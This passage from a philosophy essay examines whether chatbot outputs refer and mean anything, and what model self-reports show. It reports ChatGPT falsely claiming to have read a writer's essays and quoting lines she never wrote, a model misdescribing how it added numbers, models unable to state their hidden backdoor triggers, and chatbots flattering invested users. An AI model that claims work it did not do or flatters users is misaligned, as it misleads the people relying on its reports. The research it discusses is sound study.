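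Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have shown that models belong to such a community. Membership may require the ability to draw ordinary inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree", but a model is well placed to learn such connections between words. A greater difficulty is that a model learns from many communities at once. Americans and Britons use "endive" for different vegetables, so the word may have no definite reference in a model's output if nothing in the conversation favours one usage. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that such cases may be common, and add that people have the same problem on a smaller scale.

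Their last example is Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen. He gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would agree that Izzy can write about Peano despite his isolation, which is a good answer to the point about apples. But we naturally suppose that Izzy wants to get out, so the example doesn't show whether something with no wants or intentions could join a linguistic community.

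### Training in place of a baptism

Kripke's picture of reference, as he presented it, depends on the intentions of the people who give names and pass them on. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, propose keeping its structure and replacing the roles that only humans can fill.

Cappelen and Dever imagine a program called SmartCredit, which turns down Lucie's mortgage application because it gives her a credit score of 550. SmartCredit has never pointed at anything and has no intention to follow anyone's usage, but on their view its output still means that Lucie is a high risk. Programmers trained it on old cases that someone had labelled "high risk" or "low risk", and adjusted it until its outputs matched the labels. Cappelen and Dever argue that this training anchors the output to the property of being high risk, as a baptism anchors a name to a baby.

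The proposal has to allow for mistakes in the labels. Suppose Pat, who prepared the cases, wrongly marked three people as high risk although they had repaid their loans. Cappelen and Dever set out two options. On the first, the output stands for whatever the cases marked "high risk" actually have in common, which would be something odd, such as being either high risk or one of those three people. On the second, it stands for the property Pat meant to mark, which is high risk, and Pat misdescribed three borrowers. The second option gives the more natural result, since we would want to say that the labels were wrong. But it makes the output's meaning depend on an intention after all, although it is Pat's intention and not the program's.

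No one labels uses of "Peano" for a chatbot. For names, Cappelen and Dever adapt Evans's dominant-source view, which gave the right result for "Madagascar". In their version, a system can denote an object if that object is the dominant causal source of a body of information the system received in training. Most of what people have written under the name "Peano" presumably comes from Peano's life and work, so the name would refer to him even if some of the information is wrong.

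### Can a model defer without intending to?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that none of this is enough. Their argument has two premises:

1. Words have a literal meaning on an occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions.
2. Language models don't have intentions of that kind.

If both are true, the model's sentence about Peano isn't a false statement about him, because it isn't a statement.

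For the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so her listeners think she is talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false. If so, her intention determined which "bat" she used, although all the evidence available to her audience favoured the other one.

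They agree with Mandelkern and Linzen that Luke can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. But they point out that Kripke's chains also need an intention to defer, which is missing in his example of calling an aardvark "Napoleon". On this view, a model has been exposed to a community's use of a word but has no intention to defer to it.

Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated this kind of objection. They reply that reference can't require a speaker to intend to refer to whoever fits their main beliefs, because Luke, who intends to speak truly, would then be referring to Gödel. They find it more plausible that the speaker must intend, perhaps only implicitly, to use the name as the community does. Young children meet this requirement without being able to explain what reference is. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models can meet it, and warn against holding them to a higher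 standard than children.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that the intention can be implicit, but they think models lack even that. They give several reasons:

- Before a model processes any text, software divides it into fragments called tokens and replaces each with a number. The fragments often aren't words, and "bat" gets the same number whether it means the animal or the equipment.
- Engineers train the model to predict tokens. If it has any implicit intention, they suggest, it is an intention to predict the next one.
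- The choice of each token is partly random, so a model can give inconsistent answers to the same question. When Sita gives directions to New York University, she may choose among several wordings, but they all express what she believes.

The first reason is weaker than it looks. A model starts with the same number for "bat" each time, but Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, explain that current models then compute a representation of each word that depends on the words around it. "Bat" can therefore be represented differently in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. This also helps with an objection that Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise against Cappelen and Dever. They say that if a famous boxer is the dominant source of a model's information about "Muhammad", the name will refer to the boxer even when the output gives some other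 Muhammad his credit score. But a model that represents the two uses differently could have a different dominant source for each.

The second reason is harder to assess. Knowing how engineers trained a system isn't enough to tell us what it can do afterwards, but it does mean that anyone who thinks prediction has given rise to intentions has to argue for that claim.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye still have to explain why a chatbot's answers are so useful. They say we give the output an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced it, as we might with the ants' trail. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a model produces "Yes, a bat is a mammal", we take "bat" to mean the animal because that reading is relevant and likely to be informative. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) similarly holds that the outputs are literally meaningless but have a meaning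 within a fiction.

### Meaning something by accident

Stone and Stojnić describe the dispute as a choice among three claims that can't all be true: that chatbot output is meaningful, that output is meaningful only if it comes from communicative intentions, and that chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim. Stone and Stojnić reject the second. In later work, Cappelen and Dever reject the third, and hold that ChatGPT is a full linguistic agent that knows and wants things.

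They support this with a variant of Kaplan's case of the swapped pictures. Dr X wants a patient, Mary, to have her medication at six. The doctor looks at a watch, points to Room 9 and tells the nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But the watch stopped an hour ago, and Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. The nurse gives Jane the medication at seven, and can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions. The words had a meaning the nurse could act on, but it wasn't what Dr X intended. Similarly, someone who makes a slip of the tongue and says "tennis bat" instead of "tennis racket" has produced the word "bat" without intending to.

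These cases show that words can mean something other than what their speaker had in mind. They leave open whether words can have a meaning when nobody had anything in mind, because both Dr X and the person who said "bat" were at least trying to speak English. Someone who thinks meaning depends on intentions could say that this general intention gave the words their meaning, and that only the more specific one failed.

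So Stone and Stojnić also need their positive account. They hold that a speaker produces a particular word when the process behind the utterance selects an item that descends, through other users, from the original coining of that word. In people, this selection is fast, unconscious and prone to error, and intentions don't fully control it. If a model's training has given it items with the right history, its outputs contain English words with their usual meanings. A related reply separates how thoughts get their content from how words do. A system might fail every test for having thoughts about Peano and still produce a name that refers to him, because the name was already in use before the system existed.

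Other arguments lead to the same conclusion. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, describes Steffen Koch's view that chains of communication connect the names in a model's output to the people who wrote the training data. Wheeler denies that the model is part of those chains, but thinks that its outputs can still be true or false because of what its designers intended it to do. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, compare models with photocopiers. A photocopy of a book about Peano is about Peano, even though the photocopier has no intentions. A model's new sentences could inherit their meaning less directly, because the process that produces them is sensitive to whether text is intelligible.

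Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a photocopier only preserves a meaning that was already there, and that models respond to statistical patterns rather than intelligibility. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but completely different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as English texts, a model trained on them would end up in exactly the same state as a model trained on English. That may be true, but externalists can accept it, because Oscar and his double on Twin Earth are also in the same internal state and yet refer to different liquids when they say "water".

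The case that the name refers to Peano seems stronger. On the alternative view, a model's false sentence about Peano isn't false until a reader pretends that somebody said it. That view is possible, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye can explain our complaints about a model's errors as complaints about the meaning we gave its words. But it would make it hard to explain why one pretence is correct and others are not. A reader who had never heard of Peano and took the name to be another name for Gödel would misunderstand the sentence, and the history of the name explains why.

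### Referring words, intending to refer, and having goals

Even if the name refers to Peano, the model may not have been referring to him. Mandelkern and Linzen separate these questions using Kripke's distinction between semantic reference and speaker's reference. A photocopy, for example, can contain names that refer, though nobody thinks the photocopier had anyone in mind.

A sentence about a goal can refer to something without showing that anyone has that goal. A computer may assemble a railway announcement from recorded fragments, such as "We are sorry for the delay to the 8.15." The words refer to a particular delay, and passengers can complain that the train was really the 8.45, even if nobody is sorry. Similarly, if a chatbot produces "I want to help you finish your essay", the words "your essay" may refer to a particular essay even if the system wants nothing.

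An intention to refer would not be enough to show that a system has the goal its words describe. A court interpreter who translates a defendant's words as "I want to see my lawyer" intends "my lawyer" to refer to the defendant's lawyer, but has no wish to see that lawyer. An intention to refer is itself a small goal, so a system that had one would have at least that goal.

Something can also have goals without having words that refer to anything, like a dog that scratches at a door because it wants to go out. So even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye were right that a model's outputs are meaningless, the model could still have goals, and we would have to find them without relying on what its outputs mean.

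### "I am actually reading them"

A chatbot's sentences about itself can be meaningful and completely wrong. Stone and Stojnić discuss a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025. She asked ChatGPT to help her choose some of her essays for a literary agent, and asked how it would know which were best. The reply was that it would read them as an editor would. She sent a link, and ChatGPT's output described the piece as "stunning". ChatGPT had not retrieved the text, but when she asked whether it was really reading her work, the answer began, "I am actually reading them—every word", and quoted lines she had never written.

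The words "them" and "that" in these replies seem to refer to Guinzburg's essays, which is why she could tell that the replies were false. The system had not read the essays, so its error was not a bad description of something it had done.

In other cases the system did do something, and we can check how. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a simplified stand-in for the model, with parts that are easier to interpret, and traced which parts contributed to the answer. They then altered the original model to see whether its answer changed as they expected. They found two parallel processes. One estimated the approximate total, while the other computed the last digit of the sum, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9, and the two results combined to give 95.

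When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. This is probably because the model learned to add by whatever process gave correct predictions, and learned to explain addition from explanations people had written. An outsider could have given the same explanation, as with many of the reasons that Nisbett and Wilson collected.

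The model's report was false only about the method. On both accounts, the model was adding 36 and 59. So the study gives a reason to distrust a model's explanations of how it reached an answer, but it doesn't show that the model was doing a different task from the one it described.

### Reports that turn out to be right

Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, found that models can sometimes describe dispositions that nobody has described to them. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on questions that offered a choice between a safe option and a gamble. They trained one version to always choose the gamble and another to always choose the safe option, without labelling either choice risky or cautious in the training examples. When asked about themselves afterwards, the models trained to gamble used words such as "bold" and rated themselves as more willing to take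 risks than the cautious models did. In a similar experiment, models trained to write insecure code gave their own code low marks for security.

These reports were right in the sense that they matched how the models behaved. When the researchers trained a single model to behave in different ways under different personas, it could describe each persona's behaviour without mixing them up, which wouldn't be expected if the training had simply made words like "bold" more likely everywhere. The models were worse at describing hidden triggers that changed their behaviour. Models with a trigger were more likely than others to report that they had one, but they generally couldn't state what it was when asked directly.

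Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested models' reports of their own current states. He recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. A correct answer had to report the injection and name the concept. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did this in about 20% of trials when the pattern was added at the most effective strength and position in the network. It almost never reported an injected thought when there was none.

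A success rate of 20% is low, but if false alarms are very rare, a model's report of an injection is still good evidence that there was one. A report that nothing is there is weak evidence, because the model missed about four injections in five. Both studies used models that have since been replaced, so the figures may not hold for newer ones.

Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on intention. He inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation, so that the model seemed to have produced it, and then asked whether the word was intended. The answer was usually that the word was an accident. But if he had also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activity, the answer was more often that the word was intended, sometimes with a reason.

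So the model's answer depended partly on its own earlier states, as a report of an intention should, and not only on the text of the conversation. But the experimenter had chosen the word and created the state that seemed to justify it. As with the swapped photographs, the model explained a choice it had not made. The experiment shows that these reports respond to something inside the model, but not whether that thing is an intention when nobody has tampered with it.

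### Working out what a chatbot wants

If a model's reports about itself are sometimes right and sometimes invented, we need another way to work out what it wants. Philosophers call the general version of this problem "radical interpretation". *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes two forms of it. David Lewis imagined that we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl and have to work out what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Davidson allowed the interpreter only facts about behaviour. For a language model, Lewis's version would let us use what researchers discover about its internal workings, as in the study of addition, while Davidson's would not.

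Lederman and Mahowald explain how interpretationism applies to language models. On this view, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The system doesn't need to be conscious or to have any particular internal structure. They think this view would help with a difficulty for the comparison between models and photocopiers. If a model invents a name for something new and keeps using it, the name can't have inherited its reference from the training data, because nobody used it there. If the model has intentions, it could have fixed the reference itself, as people do.

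Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids part of the controversy over interpretationism by speaking of "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system has a quasi-desire if we can interpret it, from its behaviour, as having the desire, whether or not it really does. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider whether a model has suitable internal representations as well as stable dispositions to act. By contrast, *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that we should start with what a system does before looking for representations inside it.

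Whichever of these is right, an interpreter has to consider everything the system does, not just its statements about itself. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, asks which beliefs and desires would explain a model's replies. People usually answer a question because they want to tell the other person something. That desire might explain a model's reply, but a desire to please the user or to keep the conversation going might explain it equally well. Stone and Stojnić mention another possibility, that training has given a model a preference for certain words, whatever they mean in context. A model with a preference for beginning with "Yes" would produce "Yes, it's P" when P was right and "Yes, it's Q" when Q was right. An observer who saw only a few such answers might conclude that the model wanted to agree with people.

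To choose between such explanations, we have to vary the situation until they predict different behaviour. Anthropic did something like this before it released its Claude 4 models. According to the company's report, quoted in Daily Nous (2025), in several kinds of experiment Claude avoided tasks that could contribute to real-world harm and preferred creative, helpful and philosophical conversations. A preference that appears across different kinds of test is harder to explain as a liking for certain words. The tests can't show that it is a desire in the full sense, but an interpretationist would not require more than such a pattern.

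It also matters what we attribute the desire to. Chalmers argues that we talk to something tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the computer it runs on. If so, a statement such as "I want to write a novel" in one conversation may be no evidence of what the same model would aim at in another. Betley's gamblers are different, because training had given them a disposition that appeared across conversations. Since a model's choice of words is partly random, the answer in a single conversation may also be unrepresentative, so an interpreter should ask the same question many times.

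Suppose a chatbot says "I want to give you an honest opinion of your essay." We could show it the same essay many times, sometimes adding that the user wrote it and is proud of it, and sometimes that the user dislikes it. Stone and Stojnić cite research which found that many chatbots reliably give more positive feedback on things the user is invested in. If this one did the same, its statement would be very weak evidence compared with its behaviour, which a desire to please would explain better. If its opinion stayed the same whatever the user felt, the statement would fit the rest of its behaviour, and we would have some reason to accept it.
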